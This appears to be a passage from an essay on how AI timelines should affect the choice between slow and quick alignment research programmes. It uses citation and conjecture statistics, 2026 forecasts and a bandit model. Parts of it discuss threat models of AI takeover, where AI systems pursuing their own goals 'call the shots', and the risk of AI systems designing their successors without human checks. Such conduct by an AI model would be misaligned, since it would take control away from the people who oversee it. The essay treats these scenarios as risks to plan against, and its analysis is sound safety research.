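Van Raan (2015), in *Dormitory of Physical and Engineering Sciences*, counted the papers that stayed little cited as well as those that recovered. He took physics papers published from 1980 onwards that had averaged at most one citation a year for their first ten years, excluding self-citations. Of the 1,035,533 with another ten years of data, 389 averaged at least five citations a year over that second decade, or about 1 in 2,700. Only 41 averaged ten or more. Among papers that had been little cited for five years instead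 of ten, 1,801 of 1,522,091 recovered, or about 1 in 850. *Sleeping Beauties in Medical Research* (2019) found a similar rate, about 1 in 1,000, for medical papers with few or no citations in their first five years.

So a paper's chances of recovery fall the longer it goes unnoticed. Van Raan also found 555,276 physics papers that nobody else had cited in ten years, and only three of them averaged five citations a year over the next two years.

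These odds are probably too low for research programmes. Most ignored papers were never meant to start a programme, and many report small results that nobody needed to build on. A programme has many papers and some committed people, which gives it more chances to be right about something. The odds also describe neglected papers rather than rejected ideas. Geologists had read Wegener and thought he was wrong, whereas hardly anyone had read most of van Raan's papers. Citations measure attention, which false ideas can also receive.

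### Conjectures that stay open

Waits are easier to measure in mathematics than in science, because a conjecture is stated at a known date and mathematicians usually agree when it has been settled. Famous examples are no better a guide, though. *Reflections on the Millennium Problems* (Trefethen, 2026) mentions Fermat's Last Theorem, which took from 1637 to 1994, and the Poincaré conjecture, which took from 1904 to 2002. *Scientific and technological knowledge grows linearly over time* (Kang, Fu and colleagues, 2024) lists conjectures proved since 1960, and its early entries include waits as short as eight years and as long as 78. An average over such a list would leave out every conjecture that is still open.

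*Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, Bergal's study for the research group AI Impacts, includes conjectures that are still open. The group collected conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia in 2014 and updated their status in 2020. It used the Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. A conjecture that has been open for eighty years counts as a wait of at least eighty years rather than being left out. The results fit a curve on which half of the conjectures remain open after 117 years, which gives an open conjecture about a 6 per cent chance of being settled in any ten years.

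Hisano and Sornette (2012), in *On the distribution of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*, could not rule out a constant 1 per cent chance of proof each year, which gives just under 10 per cent per decade. But they doubted that the data allow a meaningful conclusion, because the large growth in the number of mathematicians hides the true pattern. Bergal also warns that people may remember an old conjecture better if someone has solved it, which makes waits look too short, and that hard problems are more likely to become famous, which makes waits look too long.

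In both sets of figures, a conjecture's chance of being solved in a given year stays the same however long it has been open, unlike the chances of van Raan's papers. A likely reason is that a century of failed attempts shows that a problem is hard but has little bearing on whether it has an answer. A research programme is more like the papers, since each bad year is some evidence that its hard core is wrong.

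A conjecture also counts as settled if someone refutes it, which would not be a recovery for the people who believed it. The rate may also be changing. Asia Times reports that in 2026 AI found a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, which dates from 1946.

### A range to plan with

Judging by the odds for papers and conjectures, a research programme's chance of a late recovery in any given decade is low, somewhere between one in ten and one in several thousand. These odds don't carry over directly, because neither papers nor conjectures are similar enough to research programmes. For a programme with active members and a good explanation for its failures, the chance is probably near one in ten.

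The historical cases are a better guide to how long a recovery takes if it comes at all. Measured from the low point, the six recoveries with usable dates took about 3, 13, 15, 17, 40 and 50 years, an average of 23. Six famous cases are a poor sample, but they suggest that the invented example in the previous section was too generous in giving a sound programme a one-in-ten chance of a comeback each year. An average wait of 23 years corresponds to a chance of about one in 23 each year, even among programmes that did recover.

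A planner could reasonably expect a recovery to take 13 to 50 years, with a small chance of a much quicker one. Some forecasters expect very capable AI within five years. Only energy conservation recovered that fast, and it had the advantage that the last objection to it rested on an experiment that three teams could repeat within months.

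## What date the deadline is, and how uncertain

Whether a recovery that takes 13 to 50 years is too slow depends on when the deadline falls. Forecasts made in 2026 range from 2027 to the second half of the century. Some of that spread is disagreement, but much of it arises because the forecasters are predicting different events.

### Three ways to be too late

A result in alignment research can be too late because AI systems have become better researchers than people. The result may still be correct and useful, but if the systems could have found it in a week, the years that people spent on it were mostly wasted. (Whether AI systems could really finish alignment research is a separate matter.)

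A technique can also be too late because developers have already built the systems that matter without it. A training-data filter has to be ready before pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from a huge body of text. On 30 November 2026, Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that the AI company Anthropic had put off pre-training its next model until at least January. A team with a promising filter therefore had at least a month. A team that misses one model can try for the next, but only until developers let a system design its own successors with little human checking, because those successors may inherit its faults.

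The last possibility is that people lose control of AI. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, calls this an AI takeover. In his definition, quoted in *Driverless* (Wells 2026), AI systems pursuing their own goals "call the shots", and anyone who tried to stop them would do no better than one person trying to stop the US military. Alignment methods would then be useless because nobody could apply them.

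These events need not come close together. A tool for monitoring finished models could still be useful after AI systems have overtaken human researchers, provided people are still in control. An agenda's deadline is therefore the date of the event that would make its method useless.

### Forecasts from 2026

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, has several meanings. In November, Digg reported an estimate by Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, for "Minimal AGI", roughly a system that can do the mental tasks people typically can. According to Kanchwala's *'It's Soon'* (2026), Legg's fellow founder Demis Hassabis requires human-level thinking across a broad range of abilities.

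The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses narrower milestones. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) define the Superhuman AI Researcher milestone as the point when a company would rather fire all its human researchers than give up its AI researchers, even if the humans were the best in the world. A later milestone is AI that beats top experts at virtually every task.

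The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses the broadest definition. It requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The institute asked AI experts and superforecasters (people with an excellent record of predicting world events) when most of its panel would agree that such a system exists.

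| Forecaster, 2026 | Event | Forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Legg, November | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Hassabis | AGI across a broad range of abilities | Within two to three years |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | Superhuman AI Researcher | Likely in 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |
| Lifland and colleagues, November | AI better than top experts at virtually everything | 35–65% before 2028, without a deliberate slowdown |
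| Christiano, November | Superintelligence | About 1 in 3 within a year, without a slowdown |
| Christiano, November | AI takeover | About 10% within a year, "high risk" within three |
| Ege Erdil, Google DeepMind, November | Runaway progress to AI better than any expert | About 20% before 2029 |
| Ege Erdil, November | Full automation | Even odds by 2040 |
| Expert panel, April–May | Better than 90th-percentile professionals in every non-physical occupation | Median 2050 |
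| Superforecasters, April–May | The same | Median 2047 |

Christiano gave his one-year figures in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026). His 10 per cent allows for the possibility that developers slow down. If they go ahead at full speed, he puts the risk significantly higher.

The panel's medians are the easiest figures to misread, because they assume that the event happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 per cent likely. Without that assumption, the experts' forecast is roughly a 20 per cent chance by 2039 and 40 per cent by 2050. The forecast is also a poor guide to the deadline for alignment, because a system could automate AI research or escape human control long before it outperformed 90 per cent of lawyers.

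The forecasts for 2027 rest heavily on one piece of evidence. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, estimated in November that AI progress at Anthropic was running at about twice its historical rate, with perhaps 80 per cent of the speed-up due to AI itself. Lifland and colleagues took this to mean that AI had made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Their most aggressive model had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4 per cent. When they fed the new figure into several models, they got dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher from February 2027 to the middle of 2028. Cotra (2026) calculated in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year.

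Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. Still, a result that surprised the most aggressive forecasters on the team is a reason to move one's dates earlier, though perhaps not by as much as they did.

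Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, discuss their differences in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026). They mainly disagree about whether better AI systems can keep speeding up AI research with a fixed stock of chips and data. If they can, ten years of progress might fit into six months. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to make this likely in the next three years, whereas Kokotajlo thinks it is more likely than not.

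The record of past forecasts favours the earlier dates. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had underestimated it most, experts less so, and company leaders had been a little too optimistic. Things the leaders expected in six months took six to eighteen. If Hassabis's forecast of two to three years slipped by the same factor, it would become two to nine years, though a pattern in short forecasts may not hold for long ones.

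### Planning for a spread of dates

In April 2025 Kokotajlo and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI research speeds up out of control in that year. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* had the subtitle "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The team had set the story in 2027 because Kokotajlo thought that was the most likely year, but his median, the date by which he thought there was an even chance of this happening, had already moved to 2028, and others on the team had later medians. The title was not a prediction that it would happen in 2027, since the most likely year can easily have less than an even chance.

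Suppose a researcher at the end of 2026 gives the deadline a 30 per cent chance of falling in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029, 20 per cent spread evenly over 2030 to 2034, and 25 per cent later than that. The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 70 per cent chance that the deadline falls in some other year. If she treats 2027 as certain, she will drop a project that would be ready at the end of 2029, though it has a 45 per cent chance of being in time. Planning for the median, in the middle of 2029, is also a mistake, because if she has nothing usable until then, she has an even chance of being too late.

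The spread also changes as time passes. If 2027 goes by without the event, and she learns nothing else that bears on the date, she divides the other figures by 0.7 to spread 2027's 30 per cent over the remaining dates. 2028 now gets 21 per cent and the years after 2034 get 36 per cent. Her median moves from mid-2029 to mid-2032, so the deadline was two and a half years away at the start of 2027 and is four and a half years away a year later. A decision to give up a slow project in 2026 could therefore look hasty in 2028, though the change doesn't show that her earlier figures were wrong.

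Real forecasts have moved about as much. FutureSearch traced how Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland pushed their dates later during 2025 and brought them forward again in early 2026. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reports that Kokotajlo's median for AI that replaces a company's software engineers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. In August he gave even odds to a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, and by November the whole team thought 2027 likely. None of these changes was unreasonable, since each followed new evidence, but somebody who reorganised a laboratory after each one would have got little done.

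Forecasters also have to allow for faults in their own models. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead's model gave a 70 per cent chance of automated coding by January 2030 and nearly 90 per cent by January 2035. He thought this too confident and cut the figures to 60 and 80 per cent. The adjustment is intuitive, but making none would be worse, because that would mean assuming the model has no serious mistakes.

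### Which scenario to plan for

Some people argue that alignment researchers should act as if the deadline is near, even if they think a later one is more likely. If very capable AI arrives in 2027, few people will have had time to work on the problem, so each of them can make more difference than if it arrives in 2045, when governments and many more researchers will have joined in. An early arrival is probably more dangerous too.

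Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) separates the probability of a scenario from a person's leverage in it, meaning how much good their work would do if it happened. The decision should depend on the product of the two. Forethought, a research group that studies how the world might handle advanced AI, considered three dates for the full automation of AI research: the ends of 2027, 2035 and 2045.

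It accepted both points in favour of short timelines but argued that they left out a good deal. A later date gives people more time to train researchers, raise money and understand the problem better. The effective altruism community, from which much of the interest in AI safety comes, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, according to Forethought. Eight more years of growth at those rates would make it two to six times as large.

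Forethought's less familiar point is that preventing a takeover is worth more if the future that follows is a good one. Two of its researchers each estimated four probabilities for each date: that no tiny group seizes nearly all power, that no other catastrophe intervenes, that people with good enough values are in charge, and that they do not later go wrong through bad reasoning or a failure to cooperate. One of them got, for 2027 and 2035,

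0.76 × 0.97 × 0.57 × 0.50 = 0.21

0.80 × 0.96 × 0.65 × 0.55 = 0.27

so preventing a takeover is worth about 29 per cent more in the 2035 scenario. The other researcher's totals were much lower, at 0.044 and 0.068, but the ratio was larger, at 54 per cent. Both thought 2045 worse than 2035, mainly because they expected authoritarian governments to have more influence by then.

On these figures, someone who could cut the risk of takeover by one percentage point in the 2035 scenario would need to cut it by about 1.3 to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario to do as much good. Forethought found it plausible that experienced researchers who can start at once would manage this. It doubted that funders would, since it is hard to spend tens of billions of dollars usefully in a year or two. It concluded that work against takeover has the most leverage if the date is two to ten years away, nearer two for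 researchers and nearer ten for funders. For work on improving the future in other ways, it favoured dates more than ten years away.

The researchers admitted that the same exercise on a different day could have put the 2027 scenario ahead. The percentages are guesses, and the difference between 29 and 54 is not a good reason to change careers. The distinction between probability and leverage doesn't depend on them. Suppose a researcher could reduce the risk equally by staying with a slow agenda, which can pay off only in the 2035 scenario, or by switching to quick work that pays off only in the 2027 one. If she gives each scenario a 30 per cent chance, multiplying by Forethought's leverage ratios favours staying, by 0.39 or 0.46 to 0.30. If she gives 2027 a 40 per cent chance and 2035 only 20, it favours switching, by 0.40 to 0.26 or 0.31. Forethought wrote in January 2026, before METR's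 report, and people who now think the 2027 scenario is likely have changed their view of the probabilities but not of the leverage.

The argument for acting as if time is short is therefore better as advice to individual researchers than as a way of judging research programmes, because an experienced researcher may have a lot of leverage in 2027, while an agenda that needs ten more years will have none by then, no matter how few people work on it.

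### Moving the date

The AI Futures Project's dates assume that developers go as fast as they technically can, so they leave out the chance that somebody slows development. If AI has a 50 per cent chance of beating experts before 2028 without a slowdown, and there is a 30 per cent chance of a slowdown long enough to prevent that, the overall chance is 35 per cent.

A slowdown was a serious possibility by late 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI development. According to White's *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, urged companies in September to slow down, and other major developers backed him. Policymakers' reactions were mixed. TechRadar's *Why are US AI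 giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China had called the idea a "Cold War tactic". Cheng's *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (2026) noted that other forces were still pushing for speed.

Amodei returned to the subject in November with *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which proposes principles for legislation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists them, including outside evaluators with the same access as employees and a speed limit to stop AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. Christiano wants developers to stop improving their training algorithms now. He argues that their security is so weak that a rival could steal the methods and race ahead while they paused. *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Christiano thinks fixing the security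 would take months, possibly six to twelve, and that he admits few people share his view.

Anthropic's postponed training run shows that a company will sometimes delay on its own, but one company's delay postpones the deadline only by its lead over the next company. If a rival is three months behind and does not slow down, a year's pause postpones the deadline by three months. Postponing it by years would take an agreement among all developers near the frontier, including those in China, and no such agreement exists. The pauses under discussion in late 2026 would therefore help a team that needs six more months to finish a method much more than they would help a programme waiting for a comeback.

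## The chance of a result before the deadline

How much an extra year helps a programme depends on how quickly the programme would succeed if it succeeded at all. A simple model illustrates the size of this effect. Its numbers are invented, and readers can substitute their own.

### A slow programme

Here, a programme is sound if enough work on it would eventually produce the result that people want, and unsound if no amount of work would. When work begins, the probability that the programme is sound is p. If it is sound, a breakthrough comes at a rate of r a year. For a sound programme with r at 0.1, the average wait is ten years, and the chance of a breakthrough in the coming year is a little under 10 per cent, however long the wait has already been. After the breakthrough, researchers need another L years to make it usable.

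Economists have studied a closely related problem. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2005) analyses a choice between a safe option, which pays a known amount, and a risky one, which pays out at random moments if it is good and never if it is bad. ("Bandit" is short for one-armed bandit, a slot machine.) The paper gives the example of health authorities with a new drug that may be much better than the old one or may be useless. The authorities grow gradually more pessimistic while the drug cures nobody, and a single cure shows that it is the better drug.

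The same reasoning applies to a programme that has gone t years without a breakthrough. An unsound programme was certain to have none, while a sound one had a probability of e^(−rt) of having none. By Bayes' rule, which revises a probability in the light of evidence, the probability that the programme is sound is now

p·e^(−rt) / (p·e^(−rt) + 1 − p)

Suppose a programme, like the earlier invented one, began with even odds of being sound, and let r be 0.1. After five years without a result, e^(−rt) is about 0.61 and the formula gives a 0.38 probability that the programme is sound. The fall is modest because a sound programme would take ten years on average to produce a result, so five years without one are not very surprising.

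Now add the deadline. With R years left, the breakthrough has to come in the first R − L of them. The chance of a usable result in time is therefore the probability that the programme is sound, multiplied by

1 − e^(−r(R − L))

If L is one year and the deadline is twenty years away, the chance is 0.38 × 0.85, or 0.32. If the deadline is three years away, it is 0.38 × 0.18, or 0.07.

The 0.38 is the same in both cases. Whether the deadline is three years away or twenty is not evidence about the hard core or about how the programme's predictions have turned out, so a scorer would write the same report either way. But the shorter deadline cuts the chance of a usable result by then by more than three-quarters.

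### A quick rival

Whether 0.07 is too low depends on what else the researcher could do. Suppose a rival programme is quick to try but has only a 0.2 chance of being sound now. If it is sound, a breakthrough takes two years on average (r is 0.5), and making the breakthrough usable takes another half a year. The last column shows the same rival with a 0.05 chance of being sound.

| Years to the deadline | Slow programme | Quick rival | Quick rival, less likely to be sound |
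| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 3 | 0.07 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| 5 | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.32 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

The slow programme becomes more likely than its quick rival to produce a result before the deadline once the deadline is a little over eight years away. By ten years the rival's chance has almost stopped rising, because a quick method that hasn't worked by then is almost certainly unsound, but the slow programme's chance is still rising.

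Duerr and Fischer (2025), in *Rationally warranted promise*, distinguish absolute pursuit-worthiness, whether an idea is worth working on at all, from comparative pursuit-worthiness, whether it is more worth working on than something else. The table covers only comparative pursuit-worthiness, and assumes that the two programmes cost the same and would produce equally valuable results. On those assumptions, a chance of 0.07 can be the best available. With three years left, the slow programme beats any quick rival of this kind whose chance of being sound is below about 0.10. A short deadline is therefore a reason to leave a slow programme only if there is a faster one with a reasonable chance of being right.

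But nobody knows the date. Suppose a researcher gives a 60 per cent chance to a deadline three years away and a 40 per cent chance to one twenty years away. The slow programme's chance of a result is 0.6 × 0.068 + 0.4 × 0.321, or 0.169. The quick rival's is 0.6 × 0.143 + 0.4 × 0.200, or 0.166. The two chances are nearly equal, which she would miss if she planned for a single date. If she planned for the likelier date, the quick rival would look twice as likely to produce a result. If she planned for the average, just under ten years, the slow programme would look slightly better, at 0.22 to 0.20.

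The two programmes are equal when the short deadline has a 62 per cent chance. Few people can forecast well enough to tell a 60 per cent chance from a 65 per cent one, so someone in this position might as well pick the work she is better at.

### Is this instant rationality?

This model looks like the probabilists' machine that Lakatos mocked. In his essay in Lakatos and Musgrave, he concluded that "rationality works much slower than most people tend to think".

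But the 0.38 is only provisional. Choosing the quick rival also doesn't count against the slow programme, which may be more likely to be sound. Lakatos would have allowed that choice. In the same essay, he called it wrong to assume that scientists must stay with a programme "until it has exhausted all its heuristic power", meaning its capacity to anticipate new facts. A person can leave a programme without first showing that it is degenerating.

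A more serious problem is that the model assumes people recognise a breakthrough when it happens. Lakatos denied this, and the kinetic theory of heat is a good example in his favour. Some of the five years counted as barren may have included a breakthrough that nobody recognised at the time.

The model can allow for that if we suppose it always takes three years to recognise a breakthrough. The record then shows only that no breakthrough happened in the first two years, and the slow programme's chance of being sound is 0.45 instead of 0.38. Its chance of a usable result rises from 0.32 to 0.38 with twenty years left, and from 0.07 to 0.08 with three, but the quick rival is still well ahead at three years.

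False breakthroughs do more damage. In the bandit model, one payout proves that the risky option is good, but an apparent success in research can be mistaken. Dellsén, in *Hurried Science and the Tracking Problem*, recalls two chemists who wanted to be first and announced in 1989 that they had achieved cold fusion in a small tabletop experiment, which turned out to be flawed. A quick programme under pressure probably produces more results like theirs, so somebody choosing between the two programmes should lower the rival's 0.14.

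### Guessed inputs

Duerr and Fischer think that weighing an idea's promise rarely becomes a calculation, and p, r and L are guesses here. But a guess may have little effect on the answer, and we can check by varying it and seeing how much the answer changes.

If r for the slow programme is one in 23, as the famous comebacks suggest, its chance of a usable result falls to 0.25 with twenty years left and 0.04 with three. Doubling r from 0.1 to 0.2 helps less than one might expect, because five barren years are stronger evidence against a programme that should have produced results quickly. The probability that the programme is sound drops to 0.27, and its chance of a usable result becomes 0.26 with twenty years left and 0.09 with three. No value of r gives the slow programme more than a 0.09 chance with three years left, so the quick rival has the better chance. With twenty years left, the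 slow programme has the better chance for any r between about 0.03 and 0.27.

L matters mainly when the deadline is close. If the slow programme needs two years instead of one to make a breakthrough usable, its chance of a result within three years is nearly halved, while its chance within twenty years falls by less than one percentage point.

The comparison depends heavily on p. If the slow programme had started with a 0.3 chance of being sound instead of 0.5, the quick rival would win even with twenty years left. But p is also the hardest of the three to check. Historians can collect waiting times, and engineers know roughly how long it takes to turn a demonstration into a working tool, but there is no such record of how often new ideas turn out to be sound.

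It is hard even to say how barren a record is. In the bandit model the rate of breakthroughs is proportional to the effort that goes in, so five empty years from two people are much weaker evidence than five empty years from two hundred. For alignment as a whole, nobody has a good count of the effort. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026), a forum post, puts the total so far at between 3,600 and 27,000 person-years. The post also guesses that the work is 10 to 20 per cent done and not on course to finish in time. The rate depends on who does the work as well as how many. Lakatos thought that when two teams pursue rival programmes, the one with more creative talent is more likely to succeed. (If AI systems begin to do much of the research, r will change for both programmes, perhaps by different amounts.)

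There is some reason to trust the top of the table more than the bottom. In *Revisiting the Basic/Applied Science Distinction*, Shaw (2022) conjectures that people can forecast the success of research fairly well over short periods and badly over long ones. Shaw's example is a cost-effective battery for commercial planes, which people can reasonably say is possible within five years, though the same forecast made twenty years ago would have been much more speculative. In Shaw's own rough study, scientists' ability to predict research fell sharply after about five years. So the figure of 0.32 for a programme with twenty years to run is much less reliable than the 0.14 for a rival with three.

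### What hurrying does to L

People facing a deadline will try to make L smaller, but some delays can't be shortened. Shaw mentions a study of refugee settlement in Australia that had to collect data over five years, and no extra money or staff could have made it quicker. The philosopher Toby Ord, writing about work to reduce existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something comparably bad), lists "serial depth" among the reasons some work is worth more if done early. Work has serial depth if its steps have to follow one another, so more people can't speed it up by doing the steps at the same time.

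Other delays shrink only if researchers drop some of their checks. Dellsén argues that this does less harm when everybody knows which checks are missing. If a laboratory tests a treatment on ten patients instead of the usual 50 to 200, and says so, other scientists will give the result little weight. It is worse if a laboratory loses patients from its treatment group, replaces them with patients from the control group, and publishes without mentioning it, because the result then looks reliable and other people build on it.

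Scientists knew that most of the small, hasty trials of hydroxychloroquine in the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic were weak, and a later trial with 4,716 patients found that the drug did not reduce deaths. If a method for controlling an AI system arrives just before the deadline, there may be no time for a second trial like that, so a team that saves six months by skipping tests should at least list the ones it skipped. The model counts a method as delivered whether or not it works as well as its developers believe.

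### Partial results

The model also gives a programme no credit for work that falls short of a breakthrough. That assumption suits some problems better than others. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* contrasts P versus NP, a famous open question about the limits of computation that probably needs a new idea, with the safety of steam engines. The post's estimate for steam engines is 15,000 to 30,000 person-years of work over two centuries, mostly by boiler inspectors. A deadline halfway through would still have left people with safety valves, some inspections and fewer explosions. The post's guess is that AI safety will turn out to be more like steam engine safety, with many layers of precautions, although some essential idea may be missing.

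If that is right, the model undervalues slow programmes. Suppose each year on the slow programme yields tools worth a fiftieth of the full result. Three years would add 0.06 to its 0.07, for a total of 0.13, close to the quick rival's 0.14. The rival may have by-products too. Supporters of any programme will be tempted to overvalue its by-products, so it is safest to count only those that someone outside the programme already uses.

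Researchers can sometimes design a project so that it is useful even if it fails. Duerr and Fischer describe how physicists argued for the search for the Higgs boson, a particle predicted by the Standard Model. Before its discovery in 2012, physicists expected to learn something important from the Large Hadron Collider whether it found the particle or ruled it out. Few programmes can expect to learn that much from a negative result. But a slow programme could choose experiments whose negative results would show other researchers what not to rely on, so three years without a breakthrough would still be useful.

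### Feyerabend's time limit

Weighing the chance of a comeback against its cost gave one answer to Feyerabend, who had asked why not wait a little longer. The bandit model turns that answer into a formula, which makes it possible to see what a deadline does to the limit. For someone deciding alone, Keller and colleagues work out a probability, p*, below which it is best to give up the risky option for good. Write s for what the safe option pays each year, and g for what the risky one pays each year on average if it is good. Let d be the discount rate, the rate at which the decision-maker marks down future payoffs. Then, in the notation used here,

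p* = ds / ((d + r)(g − s) + ds)

Suppose that g is twice s, r is 0.1 and d is 0.05. Then p* is 0.25. If a programme began with even odds of being sound, the probability that it is sound falls to p* after eleven years without a result, so eleven years is the limit.

Now suppose there is a deadline, after which neither option is worth anything, and that it has the same chance of arriving in any year. That yearly chance adds to the discount rate, so it has the same effect as impatience. If the deadline is on average twenty years away, d becomes 0.10 and p* rises to 0.33, which the programme falls to after about seven years. If the deadline is on average three years away, p* is 0.44, which the programme falls to after a little over two. A programme at 0.38 after five barren years should therefore carry on if the deadline is on average twenty years away, but should have stopped nearly three years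 ago if the average is three.

Some programmes that stop under this rule would have succeeded. Keller and colleagues point out that even someone following the best strategy sometimes abandons a risky option that was good, and that patient people make this mistake less often. Feyerabend was therefore right that any limit will end some programmes that deserved to continue.

A time limit set by a deadline comes from outside science, and it is not one of the permanent standards that Feyerabend thought Lakatos could keep only for decoration. Shaw would call research urgent only if people need the result by a certain date and researchers can realistically produce it by then. The same research can be urgent for one funder and not for another. Studies of where climate refugees could settle might be urgent for Germany or the United States, which may have to take them in, and much less so for Sri Lanka,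 which has more pressing problems of its own.

Lakatos would probably have resisted this kind of limit. Shaw quotes his remark that "science, as such, has no social responsibility", and Lakatos thought that science should follow its own inner life and leave Parliament to decide how to apply the results. But the limit doesn't interfere with his standards for judging programmes. Scorers can still apply them, and people who need a result by a certain date can decide separately which programme to work on.

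A deadline supplies the limit that Feyerabend found missing, but only for people who want the result for that purpose. Someone who studies agent foundations because the mathematics is interesting has no reason to stop when the deadline passes. Even for the others, Feyerabend could apply his question to the date and ask why the deadline shouldn't be a little later than they think. That is a better question to argue about, because the evidence on AI timelines has little to do with anyone's favourite programme. People still have a motive to believe in deadlines that suit their own agendas, late ones if the agenda is slow and early ones if it is quick. A group choosing between agendas would therefore do well to write down its forecast of the date before discussing any of them.

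## Whether AI systems could finish the work

The model in the previous section assumes that research continues at its present speed until the deadline. This is an odd assumption, because if the deadline is near, the reason is that AI systems are getting good at research. They may do much of the work in the last year or two, and they might finish a programme that people could not finish in the same time.

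### Unfinished research as instructions

Vladimir Nesov (2025) used this possibility to defend slow research in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*. When capable AI researchers arrive, people will have to tell them what to work on, and can direct them well only towards lines of research that people already partly understand. People can include a half-finished agenda in the instructions. Without one, they would have to rely more on the AI systems' own judgement of what is worth pursuing. Nesov concluded that it can be reasonable to work on problems that human effort alone would not solve for decades, such as those in agent foundations and decision theory (the theory of how an agent should choose). Work on AI control or on how language models work internally is more likely to be useful soon anyway.

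Nesov's argument would apply even to someone who was sure the deadline was three years away. In the two-programme example, by contrast, the main thing in the slow programme's favour was a chance that the deadline was twenty years away.

People would hand over something close to a programme's plan, which Lakatos called its positive heuristic. Five barren years could be very useful to an AI researcher if they produced a clear statement of the problem and a list of dead ends, but they would not be if they produced only patches.

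### Who would direct the AI researchers

Somebody has to choose to spend AI labour on the programme. In a reply to Nesov's post, Nikola Jurkovic expected the leaders of the AI companies, or AI systems they defer to, to make that choice. If they do not respect an agenda, their AI researchers will probably not pursue it, and the human work will have been wasted. Jurkovic therefore thought that people with slow agendas should work hard on building credibility and on explaining how their research will help in a way that many others accept. He also suggested leaving engineering-heavy projects until engineering needs few resources.

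John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thought company leaders would hardly matter, because no company stays far ahead for long, and as long as one of the leading companies sells access to its models, outsiders can use them for any research. Outsiders just need the skill to use them well. Lucas Teixeira answered that the companies control the computing power, and that once AI can do research by itself, they will turn much of that power to their own projects, leaving outsiders unable to compete. Wentworth replied that at least five companies had plenty of computing power, that only one needed to sell access, and that alignment research might not need much. Thane Ruthenis, another commenter, thought companies might stop selling their best models once the models became useful for cyberattacks, and that if progress speeds up, a model ninety days behind the best could be far worse.

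Charbel-Raphaël, also in the replies, thought that short timelines make long-horizon research less useful, probably by a factor of ten. Deep theory also takes time away from work on existing AI systems or on policy. He doubted that current work in agent foundations is heading in the right direction, and if it isn't, handing it to AI systems could entrench bad ideas. He also suspected motivated reasoning, since Nesov's argument gives people with slow agendas a reason to carry on.

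The factor of ten is a guess, and people with quick agendas have motives of their own. The worry about bad ideas is more serious. AI systems would have no shortage of labour, so if they started from a programme that had drifted as Carnap's did, they could produce more papers about coloured balls in a month than his school did in decades.

### The example with a fast last year

With three years left, the slow programme had a 0.07 chance of a usable result by the deadline and its quick rival had 0.14. Now suppose that research in the last year runs at ten times its present speed. Three calendar years then contain 2 + 10 = 12 years of research. The slow programme needs one of them to make a breakthrough usable, so it has eleven in which to find it. The rival needs half a year and has eleven and a half. The chances become

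slow programme: 0.38 × (1 − e^(−0.1 × 11)) = 0.25

quick rival: 0.20 × (1 − e^(−0.5 × 11.5)) = 0.20

The rival gains less from the speed-up because it would probably have succeeded already if it were sound. But the speed-up is uncertain. If its probability is q, the slow programme's chance of success is about 0.07 + 0.18q and the rival's is about 0.14 + 0.06q, so the slow programme has the better chance only if the speed-up is at least about 59 per cent likely.

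Those figures credit each programme with everything that AI systems do in the last year. A team deciding what to work on now should ask what its own work would add. If AI systems would take up both programmes anyway, the slow programme would reach 0.22 after ten fast years without any earlier human work. Two years of human work beforehand would add only 0.03, and almost nothing to the rival. The team's work would matter most if the speed-up never came, and in that case the rival is the better choice. By this measure, the slow programme is the better choice only if the speed-up is at least 74 per cent likely.

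The answer changes completely if Nesov is right and AI systems would ignore the slow programme unless somebody had kept it going. The team's work is then worth the whole 0.25 if the speed-up comes. If AI systems would still take up the rival without help, the slow programme is the better choice when the speed-up is at least 23 per cent likely. So the speed of AI research matters less than whether AI systems would take up the slow programme by themselves.

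### Steps that more workers cannot speed up

More workers speed up parallel work, whose parts can be done at the same time, such as testing 150 training methods, but they don't speed up research that has serial depth. Another commenter on Nesov's post gave ageing research as a contrast. Much of it involves collecting data on very slow processes, and no number of AI researchers can collect thirty years of data in one year. People who expect AI to solve ageing therefore have a good reason to start collecting data now.

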